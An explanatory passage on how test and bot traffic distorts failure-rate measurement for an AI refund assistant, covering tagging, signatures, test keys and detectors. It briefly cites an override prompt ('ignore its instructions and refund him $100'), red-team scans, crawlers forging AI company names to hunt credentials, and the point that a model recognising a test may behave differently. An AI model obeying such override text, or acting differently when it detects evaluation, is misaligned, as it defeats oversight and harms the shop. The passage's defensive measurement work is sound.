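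*Practical Linked Data Access via SPARQL* (Bielefeldt, Gonsior and Krötzsch, 2018) describes a similar grey area in queries to Wikidata, the public database that supplies facts to Wikipedia. It divides them into *organic* queries, which serve a person's immediate need for information, and *robotic* queries, which programs send without close supervision. Some applications that let a person schedule thousands of queries from a browser fit neither description well. The researchers recommend treating doubtful cases as robotic, so that a few heavy users don't distort the picture of what people in general want. Analysts can still study those cases separately.

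The shop could likewise group doubtful requests separately and report its failure rate with and without them. Suppose customers send 1,000 riddles and other trials a month on top of the 80,000 real requests, and the assistant fails on 40% of the trials. The failure rate is 3% without the trials and about 3.5% with them. The 3% better estimates how often refunds go wrong, while the 3.5% is closer to how often customers see the assistant fail.

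When the shop is looking for new kinds of failure, it shouldn't discard the trials. A customer who tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and refund him $100 may be curious or a thief. If the assistant pays, the shop has found a serious fault either way.

### The effect on the failure rate

Let *c* be the share of logged requests that are tests. The failure rate in the whole log is then:

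observed rate = (1 − c) × real-use rate + c × test rate

The shop's 20,000 tests are a fifth of the 100,000 requests in its log, so *c* is 0.2. If the tests are routine checks that the assistant fails 0.5% of the time, the observed failure rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 2.5%. The assistant seems better than it is because the checks are easy. If the tests come from a security scan and the assistant fails 30% of them, the observed rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30% = 8.4%. The failure rate for customers is 3% in both cases.

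Subtracting the real-use rate from both sides gives the size of the error:

observed rate − real-use rate = c × (test rate − real-use rate)

The error therefore depends on both the number of tests and how much their failure rate differs from that of ordinary traffic. A few unusual requests can distort the observed rate more than many ordinary ones. A scan with the same 30% failure rate would still raise the observed rate from 3% to 4% if it made up only 3.8% of the log.

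Errors can also cancel out. With about 18,300 routine checks and 1,700 scan requests, the tests would fail 3% of the time overall, the same rate as real use, so the log would give the right failure rate. But a fifth of the failures that reviewers read would come from tests.

Reading more records doesn't correct the distortion. In the month of the scan, a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about 84 failures, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 10% for the failure rate. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the same wrong figure of 8.4%.

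The scan also makes it harder to find out what is wrong. Voucher orders cause about two thirds of the real failures but only about a fifth of the 8,400 in the log, because 6,000 of those came from the scan. A reviewer who reads logged failures at random will mostly see ones from the scan.

### Distorted topics and user counts

Researchers have measured this problem in much more detail for web search engines, which have had it for decades. Duskin and Feitelson, in *Distinguishing Humans from Bots in Web Search Logs*, describe one source in a 2002 AltaVista log that sent 22,580 queries, typically in sequences exactly five minutes apart. Of these, 16,502 were "britney spears" and 615 were "halibut". Anyone who used the log to rank popular topics would have overestimated public interest in both.

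Distorted topic shares can give the refund shop the wrong overall failure rate even if it measures failures in a clean test suite. If all 20,000 checks concern ordinary card purchases, voucher orders fall from 5% of the log to 4%. If the shop then weights its suite results by these shares, it gets 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 41% = 2.6% instead of 3%, although it has measured the failure rate for each kind of order correctly.

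Tests can inflate either the number of users or their average activity. A probe that opens a new account for each of its 8,640 monthly requests adds 8,640 apparent customers. A probe that always uses one account adds only one, but makes the average customer look much busier. *A Large-scale Study of Automated Web Search Traffic* (Buehrer, Stokes and Chellapilla, 2008) reports that one user ID searched for "mynet" 12,061 times in a sample of about 100 million requests to a large search engine on one day in 2007. Adding that ID to a group of 1,000 users who made five searches each would raise the average from 5 searches per user to about 17.

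Removing busy accounts doesn't always solve this, because a person and a program can share one. Another user ID in the sample first made five searches for shops such as Pottery Barn in about seven minutes and clicked four times, then sent 6,529 queries in three hours without a click. Buehrer and colleagues suggest that people who write such programs often use the search engine themselves. The shop would have the same problem if an engineer tested the assistant from the account she uses for her own purchases.

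Automated traffic can also come from many accounts that each send few queries. *SBotMiner*, a study of coordinated search bots of this kind, attributes 123 million page views to them, or 3.8% of the traffic in samples from two months. Duskin and Feitelson classified only 0.58% of users in a log from the internet company AOL as bots, and left 7% unclassified. The first figure is a share of traffic and the second a share of users, so they don't contradict each other. Neither study had a complete list of which users were bots, so both depend on the researchers' criteria.

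These studies separate people from software, but not all software traffic is testing. Buehrer and colleagues describe a program that searched for what seemed to be financial news about particular companies, probably to collect information that somebody wanted. The search logs therefore can't show what share of an AI system's log consists of tests, but they are good evidence that a few programs can dominate the log of a system that millions of people also use.

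### Misleading trends and comparisons

Suppose the assistant's real failure rate stays at 3%, but the shop raises its routine checks from 20,000 to 40,000 before a big release. The observed rate then falls from 2.5% to 2.2%. Teams often test more around a release, which is also when they most want to know whether the failure rate has changed.

Someone who judged people's interest in Wikidata by its total query traffic over twelve weeks in 2017 would have concluded that growth was slowing when it was speeding up. The log for those weeks contained about 212 million valid queries, and Bielefeldt and colleagues classified only 0.31% of them as organic. Between the first four weeks and the next four, total traffic grew by 17% and organic traffic by 4%. In the last four weeks, total traffic grew by 9% and organic traffic by 26%.

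The organic figures depend on how the researchers classified the traffic, which required some manual judgement. One client that appeared to be a browser sent the same query three million times. If the researchers had counted those queries as organic, the queries would have made up more than 80% of the organic traffic.

Test traffic can make one version look worse in an A/B comparison even if both are equally good. Companies normally keep each account on one version, so a monitoring program with a permanent account always tests the same one. Suppose the shop divides its 80,000 real requests equally between two versions that both fail on 3% of them, and all 20,000 routine checks, 100 of which fail, go to the old version. The old version's failure rate in the logs is then 1,300 out of 60,000, or 2.2%, while the new version's is still 3%. A difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance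 with this many requests, so a standard significance test would support the false conclusion that the new version is worse.

Spreading the tests evenly between the versions removes this bias but makes real differences look smaller. If the old version fails on 3% of real requests and the new one on 4%, the log shows 2.5% and 3.3%. The difference shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.8 because only 80% of the requests come from customers.

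### Downloads as a measure of use

Figures on how widely people use AI tools can have the same weakness. Many agents connect to their tools through *MCP servers*, small programs that each offer one or more tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) relied on monthly downloads of 3,854 MCP servers to estimate which tools agents use.

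A download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent ever called it. A developer who tries a server once can add as much to the count as a company whose agents call it all day. A test program that installs the server on a new machine for every run can add a download each time. The count also misses real use of servers that run remotely and need no download. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers pilot, not which ones they use in routine production.

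Stein also compared the downloads with recorded uses on Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. IT tools made up 90% of the downloads but 80% of the uses. If the Smithery data are more accurate, the downloads understate the share of other tools by half. The comparison is rough because the Smithery data cover only January to August 2025, while the downloads run from November 2024 to February 2026.

Because of these limits, Stein concentrates on shares and trends instead of total use. A main finding is that tools for taking actions, such as editing files or sending e-mails, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. This is good evidence that developers have become more interested in such tools, but weaker evidence about routine use, because developers may try out action tools more often than they deploy them.

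### Test prompts that return to the test suite

A contaminated log can also spoil the test suite. Developers often take new test cases from the log, and if they can't recognise their own tests there, they may put them back into the suite as examples of real use.

Suppose the shop runs its 200-case suite against the live assistant 100 times a month. This adds 20,000 requests to the log, which fail at the suite's rate of 1.4%. Combined with the customers' requests, they give the log a failure rate of 2.68%. The developers then replace the suite with a large random sample from the log, and the new suite also fails about 2.68% of the time. The two rates would match whatever customers experienced, because the new suite is a sample of the log, so the match is not evidence that the suite represents real use.

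The new suite is still an improvement, since four fifths of its cases come from customers. Building a suite only from failures can do more harm. In the month of the security scan, about 71 of every 100 failures in the log come from the scan and 20 from voucher orders. If the developers turn 100 random failures into regression tests, they will probably work on the scan requests first. Suppose they reduce the scan's failure rate from 30% to 10%. When the scan runs again, the log's failure rate falls from 8.4% to 4.4%, and the assistant passes many more of the new regression tests. Both the log and the tests show a large improvement, but customers' requests still fail 3% of the time.

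The difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its release decisions could have this problem because they come from production. If a tester typed one of them into ChatGPT, it could later be mistaken for real misuse. This has not been documented, and Williams and colleagues excluded employees' traffic from their ChatGPT sample.

Contaminated logs can also affect the system itself. Coveo trains its machine-learning models on the same analytics data that its filters only partly clean. Buehrer and colleagues point out that search engines may use clicks, or their absence, to rank results. One user ID in their sample had 56,281 queries and no clicks, while another had 1,892 requests with clicks on 1,874 of them. A search engine that learned from this behaviour could change the results people see, and people's later clicks would then partly reflect the bots' earlier ones.

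### The observer's polluted evidence file

Tests can contaminate a log by writing to its files directly, without sending the system any requests. This happened to the observer that Wu built for the personal assistant. The observer's automated tests ran on the same machine as the live assistant, and Wu hadn't given them a separate directory. For about two months, they added invented failures to the observer's real score history about three times a day. The observer normally ran once a day, so the invented entries may well have outnumbered the real ones.

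The invented failures were discovered only when Wu collected this history to decide whether to put the observer's verdicts into effect. They all carried a made-up date from the test data, so they were easy to recognise once someone looked. In a separate fault, preview runs that should have saved no records also saved their results as production records.

Wu stopped the tests from writing to the history. Before reading the data from the next period, Wu set a rule to exclude any entries from this source, and it matched none. Wu takes this as confirmation that the repair worked. It is reasonable evidence for that one source, but the rule would have missed invented entries that another test wrote in a form Wu didn't expect.

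## Self-declared tags and what they cannot prove

Wu could recognise the observer's invented failures because they happened to share a made-up date. Developers can make test requests recognisable on purpose by having every test program label its own. Such a label is a *self-declared tag*, because the caller marks its request as a test without offering proof. If the refund shop's engineers and monitoring programs tagged all 20,000 of their monthly checks, an analyst could remove them from the log with one query condition.

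### A tag's route to the log

A request to a web service has a body, which for the refund assistant contains the customer's message, and *headers*, short named fields with information about the request. The User-Agent header, for example, gives the name of the software that sent it. Suppose the shop's test program adds a header called `x-shop-test` to a made-up claim for broken headphones. Five things then have to happen:

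1. The shop's application reads the header when the request arrives.
2. The application writes the tag into its log entry for the request.
3. It passes the tag on with every call it makes to other software, such as the refund tool.
4. That software writes the tag into its own log entries.
5. The analyst's query excludes tagged entries before counting failures.

The second step, configuring the log to record the header, is easy to miss. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* recommends recording the User-Agent header and requiring developers to select any other header explicitly, because headers can contain sensitive information. If nobody adds `x-shop-test` to the logging configuration, the log will contain no tags even though the test program tags every request.

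The third and fourth steps matter because one request leaves many entries. The headphones claim leaves eight: one for the incoming request, four for model calls and three for tool runs. If only the first has the tag, an engineer who counts time-outs in the refund tool's entries will also count those from tests. Entries from one request normally share a trace number, so the engineer could use it to find the tagged entry, but this is extra work and fails if any component doesn't pass the number on.

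OpenTelemetry passes on such information through *baggage*, a set of named values that travels with a request from one service to the next. According to OpenTelemetry's *Baggage*, automatic instrumentation adds these values to the headers of most outgoing requests, but not to the log. Each service has to copy the tag from the baggage into its own log entries, although several programming languages have a ready-made component that does this for spans.

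Uber, the ride-hailing company, sends test requests through its live services in this way. Uber's *Simplifying Developer Testing Through SLATE* describes a system in which a test request carries a value that typically begins with "uber/test". Routing software uses the value to send the request to the version under test, while production services do the rest of the work. Uber's *Shifting E2E Testing Left* explains that the company also keeps stored test data apart, either by putting it in its own store or by marking it in a column of the production database so that queries can filter it out. In the refund shop, this would keep made-up orders out of the sales figures as well as the failure rate.

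Tags are especially easy to lose when one program leaves work in a queue for another to pick up later. *Testing asynchronous workflows using OpenTelemetry and Istio* (2025), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, lists the need to adapt services and message handling as a drawback of this approach. If the shop's confirmation e-mails wait in a queue and the queued message doesn't include the tag, the e-mail program will log a test as an ordinary message to a customer.

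### Tags in current products

OpenTelemetry has a standard attribute for marking synthetic traffic, `user_agent.synthetic.type`. OpenTelemetry's *User agent* defines two values, "bot" and "test", and allows custom values where neither fits. At the end of May 2026 the attribute still had the status "Development", so it may change, and developers had to switch it on. It is also optional in *Semantic conventions for HTTP metrics*, where a company can use it to split request counts and response times by kind of traffic without reading individual records.

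If the shop excludes both values from its failure rate, it loses the travel agency's 300 claims, which are real use by a bot.

Datadog, a monitoring company, runs tests that check whether a customer's website or service works. Datadog's *Identify Synthetic Bots* describes a header on these tests' requests called `sec-datadog`, which identifies the test that sent the request, and another called `x-datadog-origin`, which has the value "synthetics". The User-Agent header also identifies Datadog by default, but a developer can replace it with a custom value, as they might to test how a page looks on a particular phone.

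Tests that run in a browser are also marked by a variable and a pair of cookies. A page's code can check the variable before it starts collecting analytics, although on Firefox the variable may arrive too late. On Chrome and Edge, the cookies cover only the first address the test opens, so a shop that relied on them alone could count the later steps of a Chrome test as a customer's activity. Datadog recommends combining several methods.

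The security company Palo Alto Networks sells a *red-teaming* service, which attacks a customer's AI system with hostile prompts to find its weaknesses. In April 2026 it began adding a header with a random identifier to every request the service sends. The company's *Dedicated Trace Header in Outbound AI Red Teaming Requests* says this lets a customer isolate all red-teaming traffic with a single query. In the month when a security scan raised the refund assistant's observed failure rate to 8.4%, such a query would have removed the scan's 20,000 requests and brought the rate back down to 3%. The shop could still study the scan's 6,000 failures separately.

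### Tags that the receiver infers

A caller can set OpenTelemetry's attribute to identify itself, but other software can also set it after detecting a test. These are different kinds of evidence. The caller has direct information about the request's purpose, though its tag may be deliberately false or wrong because of bad configuration. The receiver has to infer that purpose from the data available to it.

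The caller supplies much of what the receiver can see. In a proposal for OpenTelemetry's Python tools, JacksonWeber (2025) set the attribute by searching the User-Agent header for patterns typical of tests and bots. The code was for software that sends requests, but a receiver could use the same method. A test program that gives the name of an ordinary browser gets no tag. Pattern matching can also tag real use by mistake. A search for just "test", for example, would match a shopping app called LatestDeals.

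In OpenTelemetry, the software that sets the attribute determines what counts as a test or a bot, so two services in one company may apply different rules. The attribute holds only the category, so the shop should use a second field to record which program set the tag and by what rule. If a rule turns out to be faulty, analysts can ignore the tags it produced and keep those that the test programs declared.

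### Good tagging practice

Test programs should tag their requests when they send them, because analysts often can't recover a request's purpose from the log later. The shop can put the tag in code that all its test programs share, so nobody has to remember to add it to each new test. Engineers who type their tests into the public chat window need test accounts that add the tag automatically. A tag that names the test and the run is more useful than a plain "test", because analysts can then separate routine checks from a security scan.

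Each service should pass the tag on, but only within the company. OpenTelemetry warns that baggage can leak to outside companies because the instrumentation adds it to most network requests. For example, if an engineer used the name of an unreleased feature as a tag, the shop's payment company could receive it. The application can remove the tag from calls that leave the shop's network and still write it into its own entry for each call.

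The log should also distinguish requests that are known to be real from those whose purpose is unknown. Uber treats every request as production traffic unless a tag marks it as a test. This is the right default for routing, since an untagged request may come from a customer who needs an answer, but using it for counting means treating a missing tag as evidence of real use. Elizabeth reports in *The World Now Has More Bot Traffic than Human Traffic* that the monitoring company SigNoz counted visitors to its website as human unless their declared names or a few other signs identified them as bots. On inspection, a quarter to a third of the page views counted as human came from bots, including one that visited at about four every morning.

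The refund shop could call a request "real" only if there is some positive evidence for it, such as bank records showing that a customer paid for the order. Suppose 70,000 of its untagged requests meet this standard and 12,000 do not. The shop can then report its failure rate with and without the 12,000. It shouldn't just discard them, because some would come from customers who can't find their order number, and the assistant may fail these customers more often.

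Analysts should exclude tagged records from a calculation, but the shop should keep them. An example from Grafana Labs, another monitoring company, instead collects no data from visitors whose User-Agent header matches a list of names. The list includes curl and Python-urllib, general tools that programs use to send requests. This may suit a company that wants to know how fast its pages load for people, but it could leave the refund shop with no record of the travel agency's 300 claims.

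Deleting records saves money. SigNoz deletes thousands of bot events a week, and its analytics supplier charges for each event. As a compromise, the shop could store only a count of successful uptime probes and keep full records of everything else for as long as it keeps customers' records.

The tag should stay out of the model's input, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. A header doesn't normally reach the model, but the tag can get there in other ways. Suppose the shop copies Uber's method and stores the tag in a column of its order database. If the order tool returns the whole row, the word "test" will appear in the model's input next to the order number. Engineers can catch this by reading the complete input, including tool results, for a few tagged requests.

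### Missing tags and mistaken tags

Tagging can go wrong in two directions. A test can lack a tag, or a real request can have one. If analysts treat every untagged request as real, their failure rate is:

untagged failure rate = (real failures − real failures tagged by mistake + untagged test failures) / (real requests − real requests tagged by mistake + untagged tests)

Suppose the shop's 20,000 tests are routine checks with a failure rate of 0.5%, and 90% of them have a tag. The 2,000 untagged tests, with their 10 failures, stay mixed in with the customers' requests. The failure rate for untagged requests is then (2,400 + 10) / (80,000 + 2,000), or 2.94%. This is much closer to the customers' true rate of 3% than the whole log's 2.5%, so even incomplete tagging is worthwhile.

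Tagging works less well when the tests are hard. If the 20,000 tests were a security scan with a failure rate of 30%, the 2,000 untagged ones would add 600 failures. The failure rate for all untagged requests would then be 3,000 out of 82,000, or 3.66%. The shop also can't tell from the tags alone that it has tagged 90% of its tests, because the untagged tests look like customers' requests.

Mistaken tags can do more damage. Suppose several travel agencies build their claims software from the shop's own test program and copy its configuration, including the tag. The log now marks 5,000 real requests as tests, and 500 of these failed. With the routine checks, the result is:

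| Part of the log | Requests | Failures | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log | 100,000 | 2,500 | 2.50% |
| Untagged, before the copying | 82,000 | 2,410 | 2.94% |
| Untagged, after the copying | 77,000 | 1,910 | 2.48% |
| Tagged, before the copying | 18,000 | 90 | 0.50% |
| Tagged, after the copying | 23,000 | 590 | 2.57% |

The filtered figure of 2.48% is now slightly further from the truth than the unfiltered 2.50%. The shop would see its failure rate drop from 2.94% and might credit its latest release. The filter also hides about a fifth of the real failures. A log audit that samples only untagged requests will never find them, however many records its reviewers read. If something specific to the agencies' claims makes them fail, the shop may not discover it.

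The failure rate may not change. If only 150 of the 5,000 requests had failed, the same 3% as for other customers, the untagged failure rate would still be 2.94%. The shop would miss those 150 failures without any change in its main figure.

In the case of the 500 failures, the tagged records' failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2.57%, which is a warning sign. The failure rate for routine checks rarely rises fivefold while the rate for customers' requests falls, so an analyst who saw both figures would have good reason to read some of the tagged failures. If the shop had deleted the tagged records, it would have lost both the warning sign and the records of those failures.

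False tags may also be deliberate. A team judged by the failure rate has a motive to tag awkward requests as tests. If someone on the team tagged 500 failures as tests after the fact, and no successes, the rate would fall from 2.94% to 2.34%. This is another reason to record who set each tag.

### Log hygiene and security

Tags can keep the records of honest callers tidy, but they prove nothing, because anyone who can send a request can add a header to it or leave one out. They therefore can't provide security, which has to work against callers who lie. Customers who try out the assistant with riddles won't tag their requests, and neither will outsiders who run a benchmark through a public interface.

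A tag must therefore never exempt a request from monitoring, limits or access checks. Exemptions are tempting because tests often run into these controls. A load test exceeds the limit on requests per minute, a scan sets off alarms, and a regression test gets stuck when the assistant verifies the customer's identity. But if the shop waives these controls for tagged requests, any thief who learns the name of the header can bypass them too.

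Palo Alto Networks says that using its header to filter out the scan's attack prompts will spare security teams false alarms, and that the header can also help with "supporting policy control". The shop can safely exclude these requests from a failure rate if it keeps the records. But silencing alarms for every request with the header would also silence them for a real attacker who copied it. The random identifier doesn't prevent this if the filter checks only that the header is present.

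### Falsely named AI crawlers

People already forge this kind of label on a large scale. AI companies use *crawlers*, programs that read web pages automatically, and each crawler sends its name in the User-Agent header. Many website owners admit crawlers based on this name. *Threat Actors Posing as AI Crawlers* (2026), by GreyNoise, a security company that observes scanning across the internet, describes a group of programs that used the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies while looking for files that contain passwords and access keys.

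Six of the names, belonging to crawlers or services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, came from the same 824 internet addresses between July 28 and August 23, 2026. None of these addresses was on the lists that the four companies publish. The false ClaudeBot name matched the real name of Anthropic's crawler character for character. Another of the six names, Google-Extended, is a word that website owners use to keep their pages out of AI training. No Google crawler sends it, so all 263,849 sessions that GreyNoise recorded under that name must have been false.

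In GreyNoise's data, almost all the false visits had the same "Web Crawler" label as real crawler traffic, so a category the receiver assigns can be as unreliable as a name the caller declares. GreyNoise advises companies to "never treat a user agent string as identity" and to find every place where such a name grants access or waives a control.

GreyNoise saw only the requests, so its report can't show whether any website returned a file. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (2026) notes that the headline names DeepSeek but the report doesn't list all eight companies. Neither gap weakens the evidence of forgery, which rests on the addresses and the impossible Google name.

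PPC Land also describes a test by DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots. DataDome visited 698,214 websites while falsely using an AI assistant's name, and 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged the visit. Many of these sites may admit any visitor, so the figure doesn't show how often the name made a difference.

Estimates of the share of requests made under false crawler names vary widely. Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake* covers two weeks at one new website, where 27 of 33 visits under AI assistants' names and 692 of 799 under the name of Google's crawler failed an address check. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) covers 16 crawlers on many customers' sites over two weeks in July 2025. It reports that 5.7% of requests were false overall, but about one in six under the name ChatGPT-User. In DataDome's *AI Traffic Report*,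 the highest rate for any crawler was about 2.4%.

HUMAN Security also sells protection against bots, and the companies' customers and methods differ. The share of false visits probably also depends on how many real ones a website gets. An unknown website gets few visits from real crawlers, but programs that scan the whole web still find it, so false visits make up a large share. No single rate applies everywhere, and a security decision shouldn't depend on one, because a single false request can be enough to steal a password.

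None of these studies shows that anyone has forged a test tag. But the sender chooses what a test tag says, just as it chooses what crawler name to give, and HUMAN Security suspects that attackers use crawlers' names because websites trust them. An attacker would have good reason to forge a tag that lifts the refund assistant's $100 limit. A tag that only moves a request from one chart to another would be less useful, though it could help an attacker avoid notice if nobody reads the tagged records.

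A tag used only to restrict requests can still harm real customers, though it seems safer. Suppose the shop made its refund tool pretend to pay whenever a request has the tag, so that tests cost nothing. A thief who forged the tag would get no money. But after the travel agencies copied the shop's configuration, their customers would get confirmation e-mails and no money. Uber limits this danger by using test users, so that a test affects only that user's account. The refund shop could likewise set up test accounts whose orders have no real payments behind them. The refund tool could then decide whether to pretend by checking the account, which the shop controls, instead of a header that anyone can copy.

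## Checking the tags and correcting the figures

The refund shop's test accounts are one kind of evidence that doesn't depend on what the caller says. Of the other kinds, the strongest comes from how the shop sets up its own systems, and the weakest from how a request looks.

### Separate test deployments

The best evidence that a request is a test is that it went to a copy of the assistant that customers can't reach. In *Structuring dev test environments*, LiveKit, a company whose software runs AI agents, recommends that teams needing full isolation give each developer a separate project with its own access key, server address and logs. If the shop did the same, those tests would never enter the customers' log, and its analysts wouldn't have to filter them out.

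OpenTelemetry's *Deployment* describes an attribute, `deployment.environment.name`, that can distinguish the test copy's records from the live copy's if they share a log. Its standard values are "development", "test", "staging" and "production". The attribute describes the running copy, not the individual request, so a caller can't change it by adding a header. For the same reason, it can't identify a probe sent to the live service, because the probe's record will have the value "production" like any customer's.

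Separation fails when someone configures a copy wrongly. If an engineer starts a test copy with the live copy's settings, all its records will be labelled "production". An engineer can also make the opposite mistake and start a live copy with test settings. LiveKit describes a simpler arrangement in which developers add a suffix to the names of their test agents. An agent without a suffix takes the production name, and LiveKit's software divides the work among all agents with that name. If a developer forgot the suffix in a project that also served customers, her unfinished version could answer some of those customers.

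Even a perfectly separate copy can't replace tests of the live service. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 existed only in production, so tests on a copy would have missed it. Some test traffic has to follow the same route as customers' requests, and the shop needs another way to recognise that traffic.

### Credentials issued only for tests

Programs often identify themselves to a service with a *key*, a secret string that they send with each request. The payment company Stripe issues separate keys for tests. According to Stripe's *API keys*, secret test keys begin with `sk_test_`, so developers can recognise them. Stripe's *Testing use cases* explains that every request runs either in live mode or in a *sandbox*, a separate space for tests, and that neither can use the other's data, so a made-up product in the sandbox can't become part of a real payment.

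A test key proves that the caller had a key the shop issued for tests. If the key works only with test accounts, it also proves that the request couldn't have moved a customer's money. This restriction is the key's main advantage over a tag. Someone who steals the key gains very little, and a customer's software can't use it by mistake for long. If the travel agencies that copied the shop's tag had copied a test key instead, their claims would have failed at once, because their customers' orders don't exist in the sandbox. The agencies would have noticed, and the shop wouldn't have filed 5,000 real requests under tests.

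Keys stop being useful evidence when people share them or use the wrong one. OpenAI's *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* warns that sharing makes usage harder to track, and recommends a distinct key for each project. OpenAI's *Production best practices* suggests separate projects for staging and production. Separate projects would help the shop tell its test copy's model calls from the live assistant's. They wouldn't help when an engineer types a made-up claim into the public chat window, because the live application would call the model with the same key whoever is typing.

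### Signed requests

Anyone who intercepts a request with a key in it can copy the key. A *digital signature* avoids this, because the caller uses a private key to compute the signature and never sends the key itself. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024), in *HTTP Message Signatures*, set out the internet standard for signing web requests, also known as RFC 9421. The shop could use it like this:

1. The test program chooses which parts of the request to sign, such as the destination, the test tag and a *digest* of the body, which is a short code computed from the customer's message.
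2. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a random number that it will use only once.
3. It computes a signature from all of these with its private key and sends the signature with the request.
4. The shop's server uses the matching public key to check the signature against the request it received. If anyone has changed a signed part, the check fails.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the parts of the request it covers, so a thief who steals the key can sign whatever he likes. The signature doesn't protect the rest of the request. If the test program doesn't sign the digest, a thief who intercepts a signed test can replace its made-up claim with his own and keep the valid signature. The server must also compare the digest with the body, since otherwise the thief can change the claim and leave the old digest in place. He could also resend the same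 signed request, which the shop can detect if it records the one-time numbers.

A less obvious failure is that the server doesn't check signatures at all, for example because an engineer switched the check off while debugging. Ordinary tests won't reveal the problem, because requests with valid signatures still work. Backman and colleagues recommend also sending invalid signatures to make sure the server rejects them. The same kind of sabotage test would have exposed the 67 empty checks in Wu's assistant.

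The shop can give its own test programs keys in advance, but it can't do this for every outside program. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth is meant for callers that the receiver has never dealt with. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current draft, in which a caller signs its request and includes a web address where it publishes its public keys. The receiver fetches the keys and checks the signature. Until it has done this, the address is only a claim, and the draft forbids receivers from basing any policy on it.

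Web Bot Auth is unfinished, and it requires a signature to cover little more than the name of the receiving site and the address of the caller's keys. Anyone who observes such a request can reuse its signature for any page on that site until the signature expires, and Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. Patton (2025), an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, wrote to the working group behind RFC 9421 that the standard's signatures might not be secure enough for Web Bot Auth. He proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature wouldn't work on another connection.

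Even a perfectly secure signature would show only who holds a key, not why the request was sent. Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the program, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission. How much the shop can infer about purpose depends on the signer. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* describes the scheme as one way the company verifies bots, and its *Bot Information for Synthetic Bot* lists Datadog's monitoring probe as a verified bot that its operator controls directly. A request from that probe is very probably a test. But end users can control some other bots in Cloudflare's directory, and one of those might submit both a customer's refund claim and a researcher's benchmark task under the same signature.

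The draft also allows a caller to sign a header that states its intent. Unlike an anonymous tag, the signature makes the caller accountable for the statement, but the caller can still lie.

### Published network addresses

The sender of a request can't easily fake its network address, because the reply goes there. Datadog publishes a list of the addresses it runs tests from. The shop can compare its log with this list to recognise Datadog's probes, even when a developer has replaced the User-Agent header. The list rarely changes, except when Datadog opens a new location. It doesn't cover tests run from the shop's own machines, so the shop would have to keep a list of those machines' addresses itself.

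An address is weaker evidence than a key because it identifies a machine. Several people may use one machine, including an engineer who runs tests and also shops from the office. A cloud platform owns its addresses and rents out the machines behind them, so someone else's program may be using the same address next month. A probe from one of Datadog's addresses may belong to a Datadog customer other than the shop.

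Published address lists can also be incomplete. At the new website that Search Engine Journal describes, 24 of 36 requests under the name of Perplexity's crawler failed the address check. Some probably came from other bots using the name, but others may have been real, because Perplexity has reportedly fetched pages from addresses outside its list.

The website's owner therefore labelled requests verified, false or unverifiable. Of 20 requests that claimed to come from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages for public use, the program labelled four false and the other 16 unverifiable because those 16 came from addresses with no host name on record. The owner then found that the addresses belonged to ordinary hosting companies and that Common Crawl's public index contained nothing from his site, so he concluded that all 20 were false. An analyst who separates tests from real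 use needs a similar third label, because failing to confirm that a request is real doesn't show that it is a test.

### Behaviour

The shop can also search for patterns such as fixed intervals, near-identical prompts and text from its own test suite. A request that arrives every 300 seconds for a month almost certainly comes from a program. Timing and repetition are evidence of automation, but automated requests aren't always tests. Wu's scheduled jobs also ran at fixed times, and the travel agency's 300 identical claims are real use.

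Accounts that belong to people can also contain automated activity. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of AI systems that sort security alerts, used 14 days of login records from user accounts at Los Alamos National Laboratory. On most days, an active account used six or more machines, and weekend activity was 68% of the weekday level. The study attributes this to automation within the accounts.

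Generated users can be detectable as a group because their activity levels are too similar. The study compared its own simulated office workers with other logs using the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone is equally active and close to 1 if one person does nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.05 for the simulated workers and between 0.25 and 0.70 in the comparison logs. If 50 of the shop's accounts each sent exactly 40 requests a month, the pattern would look strange only when the accounts were viewed together. A test designer who knows about this sign can remove it. The same simulation already matched one of the comparison logs almost perfectly in the number of machines each person used per day.

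Matching text from the test suite is stronger evidence that a request is a test. The shop has 200 test cases, and a long message is unlikely to match one word for word by chance. This check misses any test that an engineer has reworded. It can also flag a real customer's message, because developers often copy test cases from failures in the log. The analyst should therefore check whether the request is older than the test case.

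Unlike identity checks, behaviour sometimes reveals the purpose of a request. The fake AI assistants in Search Engine Journal's account asked for files with names like `secrets.yaml`, which nobody would ask an assistant to read.

### A language model as a filter

A language model could look for all these patterns at once, and the experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests it would do this well. Suppose the shop has a detector about as accurate as the one in that experiment, which flags 99% of tests and 5.38% of real requests. The table shows how often its flags would be right.

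| Log | Tests flagged | Real requests flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 requests, 20% tests | 19,800 | 4,304 | 82% |
| The 82,000 untagged requests, 2.4% tests | 1,980 | 4,304 | 32% |
| 100,000 requests, 1% tests | 990 | 5,326 | 16% |

As with a grader looking for rare failures, the detector's flags become less reliable as tests become rarer. The detector is therefore least useful after the shop has removed the tagged tests, when the shop needs it most.

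Deleting everything the detector flags could also make the measured failure rate less accurate. In the first row, the shop would remove nearly all its tests, but also 4,304 real requests. This wouldn't distort the rate if those requests failed 3% of the time like the rest, but requests that resemble tests are often unusual, and the assistant may handle unusual requests badly. If it failed on 20% of them, the shop would delete about 860 real failures, and the failure rate in the remaining log would be 2.0%. With no filter, routine checks would bring the measured rate to 2.5%, which is closer to the true 3%.

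Some of the 5.38% may have been tests after all, so the shop would have to measure the detector's error rates on its own requests before relying on either figure. Even then, it would do better to use the flags to choose which records people read than to delete records automatically.

### Why realistic tests are hard to remove

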